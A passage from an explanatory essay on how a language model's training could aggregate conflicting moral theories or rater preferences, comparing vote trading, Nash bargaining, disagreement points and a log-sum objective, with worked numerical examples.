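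Trading lets the parliament take account of stakes without a common unit. In the two prompts described earlier, members A and B favor opposite responses. A has 10 points at stake on the first prompt and B has 1, and the stakes are reversed on the second. If the weights are equal and a random draw settles each prompt, each member gets 5.5 points in expectation. If A gives up the second prompt in return for the first, each gets 10. The trade doesn't require comparing A's points with B's, because each member only has to do better under the deal than under the draw.

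In Kira's case, the delegates who count only human welfare might give up the pork pie in exchange for support on something that matters more to people. Such deals require several decisions and a way to enforce promises. Nash voting, the closest design to this in the simulated trolley problems, let networks save votes for important decisions, but it often failed to produce a compromise or reach a stable equilibrium.

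### Bargaining without delegates

Bargaining theory offers a formula for the outcome of such negotiations. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a version of the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the option with the largest value of

(u_1 − d_1)^c_1 · (u_2 − d_2)^c_2 · … · (u_n − d_n)^c_n.

Here u_i is the option's value on theory i, c_i is the credence in that theory, and d_i is the theory's value for the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Multiplying all of one theory's values by 10 multiplies the product by the same factor for every option, so the choice stays the same. Adding a constant to all of one theory's values has no effect because the constant cancels out. Splitting a theory into two identical versions and dividing its credence between them also leaves the choice unchanged.

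The survey by Halpern and colleagues illustrates the effect on inequality. One response is worth 2 to every rater, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but with a disagreement point of zero for both halves, the products are 2 · 2 = 4 and 3 · 1 = 3. (The halves have equal weight, so leaving out the exponents doesn't change the order.) This product, which economists call Nash welfare, is higher for the equal outcome.

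That result depends on the disagreement point. If failure to agree would leave the first half with 1.5 and the second with 0, the products become 0.5 · 2 = 1 and 1.5 · 1 = 1.5, and the unequal response wins. The group that needs an agreement less has the stronger bargaining position. Real negotiators can ask what happens if talks fail, but moral theories don't literally negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several conventions for setting the disagreement point. It could be the worst available value on each theory, the result of following a theory at random, or something external such as doing nothing.

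The base policy seems a natural disagreement point for a language model, but it would give every member a veto, however small the member's weight. No agreement may leave a member below its disagreement value, so any member could block a policy that it scored lower than the base policy. If the base policy sometimes produced insults and a tiny group enjoyed them, that group could block their removal unless it gained enough elsewhere. Using each member's worst available score as its disagreement value avoids this veto, but the outcome then depends on which terrible responses the developer includes.

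When two theories rank two options in opposite orders and the disagreement point is each theory's worst value, the bargaining solution is the same as a random draw in proportion to credence. Bargaining improves on the draw when a compromise exists. In the table of options A, B and C, bargaining chooses B with certainty as long as each theory has between 30% and 70% of the credence.

It also matters whether the members bargain over each prompt separately or over all of them together. In the example of the two prompts, separate bargains lead to a random draw on each and 5.5 points per member, while a single bargain over both leads to 10. A developer could implement the single bargain by training the policy to maximize

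c_1 · log(G_1) + … + c_n · log(G_n),

where G_i is the amount by which member i's average score, over all prompts, exceeds its disagreement value. At each step, this is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of scores in which member i's weight is c_i/G_i. A member therefore counts for less as it gains more, and a member with scores a thousand times as large has its weight divided by a thousand. The weights are the same on every prompt, so the best policy under this objective can't be worse for every member than another available policy.

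But like variance normalization, the formula discards any evidence that one member has more at stake overall. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut. In the Pell Grant example, bargaining over that one prompt, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, would lead the chatbot to include the information in a fifth of its responses. If leaving it out really harms the poorer students 20 times as much as including it harms the others, the chatbot should include it every time.
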